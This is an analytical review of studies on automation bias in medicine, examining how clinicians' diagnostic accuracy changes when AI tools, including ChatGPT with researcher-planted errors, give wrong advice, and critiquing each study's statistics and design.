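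The same problem affects another finding Zewe reports, that the most deferential people did worst without AI. People who know more are more likely to judge a photograph correctly when the AI is wrong, so they are less likely to be labeled deferential. This would produce some link between low skill and "deference" even if nobody ever followed the AI.

The preprint's figures only partly support Columbia DBMI's stronger claim that resistance "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with participants who had one to three years of medical experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16 points less likely to count as deferential, but those with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely. The last figure is very uncertain, so it does not show that resistance fades late in a career.

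### Seeing the AI's answer first

Comparing advice-first with judgment-first participants avoids part of this problem. The team assigned the order at random, so both groups should have had similar skill on average, and a difference in how many counted as deferential could be due to the order.

Among physicians who saw text, the share who were deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Columbia DBMI treats this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance, and Xu told it that text shown first "produced particularly strong deference". But with about 19 physicians in each group, a 19-point difference amounts to only three or four people. The increase was also the largest among the four displays, and the largest of several noisy differences tends to exaggerate the true effect.

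The floor makes such a large increase hard to interpret. If about 78 percent of physicians would count as deferential without following the AI, the share can rise by only 22 points. A real effect of 19 points would mean that almost nobody in the advice-first group answered correctly when the AI was wrong. That could be because seeing a fluent explanation first is very persuasive, or because a few of the better diagnosticians happened to be in the other group.

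Final accuracy hardly depended on the order. Physicians who saw the advice first were 2 points less accurate, with an interval from 9 points less to 5 points more. But most of the AI's predictions were correct, so deferring to it more would have helped on most photographs and hurt on a few. Average accuracy could therefore easily hide extra deference.

The lay people are a better test of the order effect because they had far more accuracy to lose and there were about 78 in each group. Their deferential share was higher with every display when the advice came first, by 8.4 points on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. The order effect is therefore plausible for both lay people and physicians, but there were too few physicians to show that they deferred to the AI's mistakes.

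## Wrong written advice from diagnosis lists and language models

In general and internal medicine, AI advice often comes as text, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a chatbot's answer. Clinicians have to judge whether the text fits the patient's history and test results, because there is usually no marked spot on an image to check.

### A list of ten diagnoses

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) reported the main results of the trial of ten-item diagnosis lists in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*. The trial's 22 physicians, all at one Japanese university hospital, ranged from interns to attending physicians. They had two minutes to read and diagnose each of 16 vignettes, which a program had written from real patients' answers about their symptoms. The vignettes gave only the history and vital signs.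 Physicians could write up to three diagnoses for each, and the team counted the answer as correct if any of them was right.

Half of the physicians also saw the program's list, which by design contained the correct diagnosis in only eight of the 16 cases. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Cases | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| List contained the correct diagnosis (8) | 84.1 | 72.7 |
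| List lacked the correct diagnosis (8) | 30.7 | 38.6 |
| All cases (16) | 57.4 | 56.3 |

The list seems to have raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8 when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 8-point loss is the difference between 34 and 27 correct answers out of 88. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anything from a 22-point loss to a 6-point gain.

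The right-hand column shows how much the team could have overestimated the effect of wrong advice without a comparison group. Physicians with the list did 53 points worse when it was wrong than when it was right, but physicians who never saw the list also did 34 points worse on the cases it got wrong. Almost two-thirds of the apparent drop therefore occurred because those cases were harder to diagnose. Any experiment that selects a real system's mistakes can have this problem. Researchers can avoid it by showing correct and incorrect advice for the same cases to different people.

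Harada and colleagues also counted omission and commission errors, but they used "omission error" in an unusual sense, to mean failing to use good advice by leaving out a correct diagnosis that was on the list. Physicians with the list did this in 14 of 88 answers (15.9 percent). Physicians without it missed the same diagnoses 24 times, so these omissions are not evidence that the AI caused harm.

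An answer counted as a commission error if every diagnosis the physician wrote was wrong and came from the list. There were commission errors in 26 of 176 answers (14.8 percent). The rate was 25.0 percent among interns, 12.5 percent among residents and 9.4 percent among attending physicians. However, only three interns had the list, and interns were less accurate with or without it, so they had more wrong answers of every kind.

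The team's later analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, is more informative because it compares how often physicians wrote down the AI's diagnoses with and without having seen them, which Xu and colleagues' skin experiment did not do. When the list was wrong, 56 percent of the diagnoses written by physicians who had it were on it, about 15 points more than among physicians who had not seen it. Roughly three-quarters of the matches that look like copying would therefore have occurred without the list, because the AI's wrong diagnoses were often ones that a doctor might think of.

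Across all the cases, the list changed second and third choices by about 18 points each and first choices by 10 points. Physicians apparently used it mainly to fill the remaining spaces on the answer sheet. Replacing a third guess with a wrong suggestion seldom removes a correct answer, which may be why accuracy fell by only 8 points.

Most residents and attending physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns looked at the list soon after reading the case. The interns' higher rate of commission errors may therefore have come partly from the order in which they worked. A hospital could change that order more quickly than it could give interns more experience.

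### ChatGPT with planted errors

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain a diagnosis as well as name it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that tested what happens when those diagnoses and explanations are wrong. Researchers led from Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025.

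The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could use ordinary reference sources and open recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The team left the recommendations unaltered for 22 physicians and put errors into three of the six for the other 22. Both groups diagnosed the same six vignettes, which avoids the problem of unequal difficulty in Harada and colleagues' experiment.

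The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. It gives no examples, which makes it hard to judge how subtle they were. Three reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers:

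| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, but the advice was wrong on only three. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the cases with wrong advice averaged 28 points, since (3 × 0 + 3 × 28) / 6 = 14. The same calculation with the unadjusted scores gives about 23 points. The trial's abstract reports only the six-case averages, so it doesn't confirm that the other three cases were unaffected. If catching an error made physicians ignore good advice on those cases, the loss on the cases with wrong advice was smaller than 28 points.

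The spread of the scores fits a large loss on some cases. The standard deviation was 30.5 points in the group that received errors and 19.7 in the other, as one would expect if physicians did normally on three cases and badly on some of the rest. However, on the same assumption about clean cases, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians still chose the right top diagnosis about 62 percent of the time when the advice was corrupted.

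NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so its advice could not have misled the rest. If the scores of those who didn't consult it were unaffected, the average loss among those who did was about 40 points per corrupted case (28 / 0.7). That is close to the gap between results with correct and wrong advice in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray trial, although the scoring was very different.

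### Lost help or active harm

All of these losses are measured against physicians who had correct advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, gives some idea of how much that advice helped. In it, 58 physicians trained to use LLMs also worked through up to six vignettes in 75 minutes. Those with an LLM scored 71.4 percent and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

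If ChatGPT's correct advice helped physicians as much in the 2025 trial as in the other one, losing it would explain nearly all of the 28-point drop. Physicians given a corrupted recommendation may have done about as well as they would have with none. The close match is partly luck, since the two trials may have used different cases and scoring, and the advice could have been much less useful to physicians who were already doing well. The 2025 trial had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the planted errors did any harm beyond the loss of good advice.

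The size of the loss also depends on how the team weighted the answers. Under the April 2025 registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians could earn 2 points for the most accurate top diagnosis, plus points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, and up to three sensible next steps. Under a later version of the plan, copied by Syfrah (2025), they could earn 18 points for the top diagnosis and at most 1 for each of the other items. If each diagnosis had one mark for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the top diagnosis went from 2 of 23 points (about 9 percent) to 18 of 30 (60 percent).

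With the later weights, the reasoning score mostly measures whether the physician named the right disease, so it adds little to the separate result for top diagnoses. About 11 of the 14 points lost would come from the top diagnosis (60 percent of 18.3) and 3 from everything else. Under the April weights, the same answers would have lost only about 8 or 9 points. This reconstruction is rough. The later weights are defensible, because a wrong final diagnosis usually matters more to the patient than a missing reason. The team last updated the record six days after the trial ended, but the copy doesn't show when the weights changed.

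### What the trials show about training

Every physician in the Lahore trial had taken the AI course, so the results show that 20 hours of training did not make them immune to wrong advice, but not whether the training helped. The physicians lost 28 points on each corrupted case, and without the training they might have lost more, the same, or less. They could have lost less because a course that teaches physicians to use an LLM well may also make them more willing to use it, and then more of them will read the bad recommendations.

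To measure whether the course protects physicians against wrong advice, researchers would need to assign physicians at random to take it or not, and then give some of each group corrupted advice. The course would be protective if the errors lowered trained physicians' scores less than untrained physicians' scores. Comparing the two groups' overall scores wouldn't be enough, because training could also raise scores by helping physicians use the correct recommendations.

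Trials without planted errors suggest that training may matter. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, whereas the trained physicians in the earlier Pakistan trial gained 27.5 points from an LLM. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites recent evidence that the benefit may depend on structured training or on how physicians and AI work together. But the Goh and Pakistan trials tested different physicians in different countries, so training is only one of several possible reasons for the difference. Training could also help physicians benefit from correct advice without improving their ability to detect errors.

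The trained physicians in the earlier Pakistan trial scored 11.5 points lower than the LLM did on its own, so they must have left some of its good advice unused. That rules out blind acceptance, but it is hardly evidence that they judged well when to accept the advice.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun hospital placements heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then diagnosed a practice case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26, and did not change for 94.

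All the students were offered the same lecture, so this exercise can't measure the effect of training either. Its abstract mentions no planted errors. The 26 students may have followed a wrong answer from the chatbot, misunderstood a right one, or changed their minds for some other reason. The students who had done worst at first benefited most, but they had the most room to improve, and some would probably have done better on a second attempt without help.

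Hayden and colleagues see signs of automation bias in how students rated the chatbot's influence. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated it as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. The researchers infer that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. The 26 worsened answers support this inference, but the ratings add little evidence because students who change an answer after consulting a chatbot will naturally call it influential. They would not have made the change if they had recognized it as a mistake.

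### A warning next to the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the same Lahore group, tested whether a warning could protect physicians who already had AI training. The 72 physicians diagnosed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone received planted errors in three of the six. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a colored light next to each recommendation.

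According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 percent, and green if it was 100 percent.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three corrupted cases, it was about 15 points on each, or roughly half the drop that such errors seem to have caused in the 2025 trial. But some of it may have come from the clean cases, because a reassuring light could have led physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. Still, it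 is better evidence for warnings than the 2025 trial is for training, because half of the physicians received no warnings. It also suggests that physicians still missed many errors after the course that a warning could help them catch.

The team presents the warnings as a way to preserve clinical judgment. They may do so if a red light prompts a physician to recheck the patient's history. But a physician could also reject the recommendation simply because three other AI models flagged it, which works as long as those models detect the error. They may detect an error that a researcher inserted into an otherwise sensible answer more easily than one they would all have made themselves, so the light could be less useful against an LLM's own errors.

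### Telling clinicians when they were wrong

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with a written AI diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. A correct decision earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 10. The researchers told participants after every case whether the recommendation was wrong. Physicians in the Lahore trials did not find out during the session, as far as the registrations describe.

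GPT-4 wrote the cases and, at the team's request, the wrong recommendations, which a physician then checked. The first four recommendations were correct and the next two were wrong. Overall, 11 of the 21 were wrong.

Participants accepted 84 percent of the correct recommendations. They also accepted 50 percent of the wrong ones, even though they received feedback after each case and the system was wrong more often than right. The 34-point difference shows that they could often tell correct advice from wrong advice, and it is larger than the 13-point difference for the internal and emergency medicine physicians in Gaube and colleagues' trial. Their trust in the system fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the 21 cases. They trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones, so, like Gaube and colleagues' radiologists, they often accepted advice that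 they rated lower.

The 50 percent figure is slightly too low, because the team counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Leaving those out would raise it to 54 percent at most. More seriously, nobody checked whether the participants really were nurses or physicians. The task was also unusual for nurses, who contribute to diagnosis but often don't make it themselves. Choudhury and colleagues say they were not testing diagnostic skill, and they had no unaided group.

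### Whether fluent text is more persuasive

An LLM writes confidently even when it is wrong, which might make its mistakes harder to reject than a wrong diagnosis on a list. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The 8-point loss in Harada and colleagues' trial is relative to no advice, and the 28-point loss in the 2025 Lahore trial is relative to correct advice, so comparing them can't settle the question.

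In a closer comparison, Cusacovich and colleagues had 13 Spanish family physicians talk to simulated patients while an LLM-based assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The researchers did not plant the assistant's errors. The physician could see its suggestions in about half of the consultations, and they were hidden in the rest. When the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched them 55.8 percent of the time if they were visible and 38.8 percent if they were hidden.

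That 17-point increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it is close to the 15 points that a bare list added in Harada and colleagues' trial. Although one figure counts only first diagnoses and the other counts all three, there is no sign here that LLM advice given during a consultation is far more persuasive than a printed list.

Apparent evidence for wrong advice may sway clinicians more than fluent writing does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed dermatology physicians wrong LLM answers with citations. Physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92 percent) when they thought no citation supported the LLM, but in 8 of 23 (34.8 percent) when they thought at least one did. These samples are small. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may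 have seen support because they already found the wrong answer convincing.

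## Experiments that record the clinician's judgment before the advice

Chanda and colleagues recorded each physician's answer before showing the LLM's, so they could count how often physicians abandoned a correct answer. Across 736 decisions, 498 answers stayed right, 105 stayed wrong, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 changed from right to wrong. The 23 harmful changes could not be seen from average accuracy alone, which rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

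A clinician's switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one is the most direct sign of automation bias. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, point out that researchers usually count every acceptance of wrong advice, including cases the clinician would have got wrong alone. Researchers can exclude those cases if they record the clinician's judgment before showing the advice.

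### What to divide the switches by

In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged what kind of disease of the larynx (voice box) a patient had, before and after seeing an AI model's answer. They switched from the right category to the model's wrong one 24 times. Whether that is a lot depends on the denominator:

| Assessments counted | Number | Share with a switch from right to wrong |
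|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 3.0% |
| Model wrong | 264 | 9.1% |
| Model wrong and clinician right at first | 102 | 23.5% |

Only the last row shows how often clinicians who had first judged a case correctly abandoned that judgment after wrong advice. The rate in the first row also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, that rate can't exceed 5 percent, even if clinicians always follow the advice.

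Counting these switches also misses some deference. The clinicians adopted the model's wrong category 57 times, and 33 of those times they replaced one wrong answer with another. They did this in 38 percent of the cases where their first answer was wrong and differed from the model's, perhaps because they were less sure of those answers. Xu and colleagues' accuracy figures for skin disease could have missed the same kind of deference.

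### Estimating tumor cells

Rosbach and colleagues' 7 percent is a rate of the first kind. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician pathology staff member, and 15 of them had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of breast and bowel tissue. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumor DNA. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye, with little formal training, and often disagree.

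The AI advice, including its errors, came from a real cell-detection model. The team trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images and used it on images from three collections. It was very accurate on about half of the study images and made substantial errors on the rest. Participants assessed the same images first unaided and then, two weeks later, with the AI. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

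To count reversals, the team treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants switched from the right side to the wrong one, in agreement with the AI. In 29, the AI helped them switch from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. Both results can be true because the count of reversals doesn't reflect the size of the errors. If the true figure is 20 percent, moving from 24 to 26 counts as a reversal, but moving from 30 to 90 doesn't.

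Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because expert judgments drift, and anyone whose judgment drifts across the threshold to the wrong side will agree with a mistaken AI. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) had three radiologists rate 50 breast ultrasound cases twice without AI, at least four weeks apart. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, their agreement with their own earlier ratings was only 0.53 to 0.60. Their agreement with each other, measured on the full set of cases, was 0.42 to 0.55.

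Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI. They could partly check for drift by counting how often participants moved to the wrong side when the AI was on the right side, since the AI's number would not explain those changes. They have published the data needed for this check.

### Time pressure

There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. But the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The team concludes that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more common.

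The evidence for greater severity is weak. The errors varied so much within each set of 19 (standard deviations of 21 and 17 points) that, by a rough calculation, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The team gives only descriptive statistics for the reversals. A 10-second timer is also a poor match for the pressure of a pathologist's working day, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

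There is better evidence that hurried participants leaned on the AI more in general. The team measured reliance across nearly all the estimates, using a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{initial}|}$$

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). But the reliance formula ignores the direction of a change, so a participant who first estimates 30 percent, sees an AI estimate of 50 percent, and then answers 10 percent scores 0.33 despite moving away from the advice. If people in a hurry make less consistent estimates, that could also raise their scores.

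### Anchoring

Rosbach and colleagues separate these reversals from anchoring, in which a number pulls an estimate toward itself without necessarily changing a right answer into a wrong one. They measured the pull with a regression, which found the weights that best predicted the final estimates:

$$\text{final} \approx 0.55 \times \text{first estimate} + 0.44 \times \text{AI's estimate} + \text{constant}$$

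The AI's number counted almost as much as the participant's own. Under time pressure, the weight of the AI's number rose from 0.41 to 0.48. This increase supports the reliance result, because the regression does take direction into account.

The two biases are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 20 percent and the AI says 40. Ignoring the constant, the weights give a final estimate of about 29. This counts as automation bias because it crosses the 25 percent threshold, though the pathologist has moved less than halfway toward the AI. If the first estimate is 40 and the AI says 80, the final estimate is about 57. That shift is larger, but it counts only as anchoring because the first estimate was already above 25. Some of the 38 reversals may therefore be ordinary anchoring that crossed the threshold.

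Anchoring is sometimes reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, and a weight of 0.44 is close to an even split. It becomes a problem when the advice is bad. Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.74 when it was closer. They seem to have recognized some of the bad advice but still moved toward it.

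That comparison probably makes the participants look better than they were. The AI tends to be closer to the truth than the participant on images where the participant's first estimate was unusually poor. A second look would often improve such an estimate even without advice, and so bring it closer to an accurate AI estimate.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The team divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. It also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, and rose by 0.08 for each extra point of confidence in the estimate made with AI. Either could be the cause in the last result, since people may feel surer of an answer because it matches the AI's.

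Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years of experience, and the team did not report whether more experienced participants made fewer of the 38 reversals. Lower reliance could also mean that experienced pathologists ignored good advice. Because the formula counts any change as reliance, they would also score lower if they were merely more consistent.

### Students and radiographers reading X-rays

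*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment with 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant received three examinations of the arm or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21. They judged whether each image showed an abnormality, then saw a heat map and judged the image again. After judging all the images in an examination, they saw the AI's yes-or-no decision and its confidence, then gave a final answer. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

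| Participants and AI decision | Correct before AI | Correct after heat map | Correct after AI decision | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 points |
| All, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 points |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |

Pooling the published counts gives losses of 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers. The difference seems much larger when the percentages are averaged over examinations, with students losing twice as much as radiographers, but some examinations had few answers from each group. Students reported changing their minds after the AI's decision more often than radiographers did (32.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.3), though that includes changes for the better.

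These are changes in group accuracy, not counts of individual switches. If ten people switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, the group would have only four fewer correct answers.

The before and after figures also aren't directly comparable, because the before figure is accuracy on single images and the after figure is accuracy on a whole examination, when the participant has seen every view. A fracture can be obvious from one angle and invisible from another, so seeing all the views should help even without AI. If it added 5 points (an invented figure), the AI's own effects would be a gain of 8.4 points when it was right and a loss of 9.8 when it was wrong. Participants judged the whole examination just before seeing the AI's decision, and those answers would have been a fairer baseline for that decision, but the researchers left them out of the analysis.

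The setting may also have affected the results. Forty of the 94 participants used a phone, and only three used a diagnostic workstation. Average trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study, among both students and radiographers. Participants who had begun to doubt a poor AI would have been harder to mislead than users of a good one.

### Whether answering first protects clinicians

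A loss of 5 or 10 points is small compared with the 40-point gap in Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray trial. One explanation is that clinicians who commit to an answer are harder to mislead. The other is that the loss measured in this design excludes mistakes clinicians would have made alone and the help they would have received from correct advice.

The second explanation accounts for much of the difference. Applying Gaube and colleagues' comparison of wrong with correct advice to the radiography study would give a gap of about 18 points (13.4 + 4.8) on cases of equal difficulty. The remaining difference, between 18 and 40 points, could be because answering first protected clinicians, but also because the tasks, participants and AI differed.

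Recording a judgment before seeing the advice doesn't guarantee protection against wrong advice. The general practitioners in Micocci and colleagues' experiment recorded their own diagnoses first and still lost 24 points after wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence either way, because participants gave their first answers two weeks before they saw the AI's estimate alongside the image.

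To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign clinicians to three groups: one with no AI, one that sees the advice with the case, and one that sees it only after answering. All three would judge the same cases, and both AI groups would get the same wrong advice. If answering first protects clinicians, the third group should do better than the second on the cases with wrong advice. If the two groups do equally badly, the smaller losses come from how researchers count.

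*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports an experiment comparing physicians who had no AI, saw its advice at the start, or saw it after making a diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least. Physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect than those who saw it at the start. All were asked to think aloud, and those who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. This is the best evidence that answering first protects clinicians, although thinking aloud may have made everyone more careful than usual.

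Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a much smaller difference among 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers at once and eight saw them after giving their own. On the findings that experts usually agree about, the percentages of correct answers were:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
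| AI shown at once | 96% | 62% | 34 points |
| AI shown after a first answer | 94% | 66% | 28 points |

The 4-point advantage on wrong advice could easily be chance. The 28-point gap is more revealing. Across all 33 findings, the radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI, so the AI can have caused very little of that gap. The findings it got wrong must have been harder for people too. (Gaube and colleagues' gap has a different origin, because they varied which cases came with wrong advice.)

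These radiologists resisted the AI's errors mainly by ignoring it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Barinov and colleagues found a similar drawback with breast ultrasound, where radiologists improved less with the AI when they answered before seeing its advice. Scores reflected how well they separated cancers from harmless lumps, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1 perfect. The three radiologists scored 0.73 to 0.76 alone, 0.77 to 0.79 when they saw the AI's advice after answering, and 0.80 to 0.83 when they saw it with the images. The AI alone scored 0.86. However, the radiologists always did the answer-first round before the round that showed the advice with the images, so some of the improvement in the second round could come from practice.

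With an LLM, the clinician's first answer can also influence the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customized GPT-4 either before or after answering. Those who consulted it before answering scored 85 percent overall, and those who consulted it after scored 82 percent. That difference was not significant, but the first group scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the study doesn't show which group would have caught more errors.

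In the group that answered first, physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The instructions told the AI to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. A physician who started with a wrong diagnosis might then have received a second opinion biased toward it. Withholding the physician's answer from the AI until it has given its own would avoid this.

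## Whether explanations helped clinicians catch errors

Hospitals can also try to protect clinicians from an AI's mistakes by showing them why it gave its answer. The hypothesis is that clinicians will recognize a wrong answer if they can see that the reasons for it are bad.

If explanations help clinicians catch errors, they should raise accuracy when the AI is wrong. Higher overall accuracy is not enough to show this. Suppose an AI is right 75 percent of the time, and explanations make clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy would rise by 10 points when the AI is right and fall by 10 when it is wrong, for an average gain of 5 points (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10). Judged by overall accuracy, the explanations would seem to help, even though clinicians caught fewer errors.

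### Boxes and comparison images on chest X-rays

In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University tested two kinds of explanation on 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians, most of them residents. It reused the eight chest X-rays and the advice from Gaube and colleagues' 2021 trial, and again gave each physician wrong advice on about two of the eight. Every answer from the purported AI, called ChestAId, came with an explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a second X-ray, described as a typical example of that diagnosis from the AI's training data. Radiologists on the team had made all the explanations by hand. The percentages of correct diagnoses were:

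| Advice | Box on the image | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 |

When the advice was correct, physicians did 7.5 points better with boxes than with comparison images. When it was wrong, they did 2.5 points worse with boxes, a difference that could easily be chance. Little of the advice was wrong, so the second comparison rests on only 191 readings with boxes and 238 with comparison images. The published standard errors for the two scores on wrong advice, about 1 point each, are too small for this many readings; the usual formula gives about 3. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with boxes being anywhere from 11 points worse to 6 points better. The team acknowledged that it may have had too little data on wrong advice to detect a difference.

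The trial can't show whether either explanation was better than none, because every physician saw the advice with an explanation. Physicians given wrong advice scored lower than in the 2021 trial, but the Johns Hopkins team graded answers more strictly and required the right diagnosis, so the lower scores aren't evidence that the explanations did harm.

The team also measured simple trust, or "reliance without verification", by dividing how closely a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the AI's by the number of seconds spent considering the advice. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick disagreement gives a large negative one, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with comparison images, whether the advice was correct or wrong. The team concluded that boxes could make physicians more likely to accept errors.

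Simple trust is the percentage of agreement with the advice divided by the seconds taken to decide, and a box is quicker to look at than a second X-ray. When the advice was wrong, physicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds on it with a box and 23.5 seconds with a comparison image. A physician who agrees completely scores 5 after 20 seconds but only 4 after 25, so boxes could raise the score without making anybody more trusting. The accuracy figures are a better guide to whether physicians were misled, and they show no clear difference.

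Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared advice with and without an explanation. The 222 physicians saw correct advice on every X-ray, sometimes with a mark showing where the problem was. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency medicine physicians and by 3.4 points among radiologists, though the radiologists' gain was not statistically significant. The team did not test whether the two gains differed, so the trial is weak evidence that explanations help nonradiologists more.

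The improvement with marked advice is not evidence that explanations expose errors, because all the advice was correct and physicians would improve just as much by trusting it more as by judging it better. The internal and emergency medicine physicians also rated the marked advice about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale. Both results would be expected if the marks simply made the advice more convincing.

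### Explanations that clinicians barely look at

An explanation might fail simply because nobody reads it. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) could check this in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* because their website recorded what each radiologist opened. The 92 participants rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, using the same BI-RADS categories as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. A purported AI suggested a category for each breast, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong by one or two categories.

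One group of radiologists could open only the suggestion, a second could also open a heat map, and a third could open the suggestion, a heat map and a bar chart. The chart showed how much the patient's age, the shape of the mass and other features had supposedly counted toward the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps and rated the features for the chart.

Radiologists chose the correct category 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28 percent when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the three groups. In a second part of the experiment, all of them had access to both explanations, and the team showed some a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. The videos made no significant difference either.

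An obvious reason the bar chart didn't help the radiologists is that they looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9 percent of the cases where they could. Lack of use doesn't explain why the heat map didn't help, because they opened it in 83 percent of cases, usually before they looked at the AI's suggestion.

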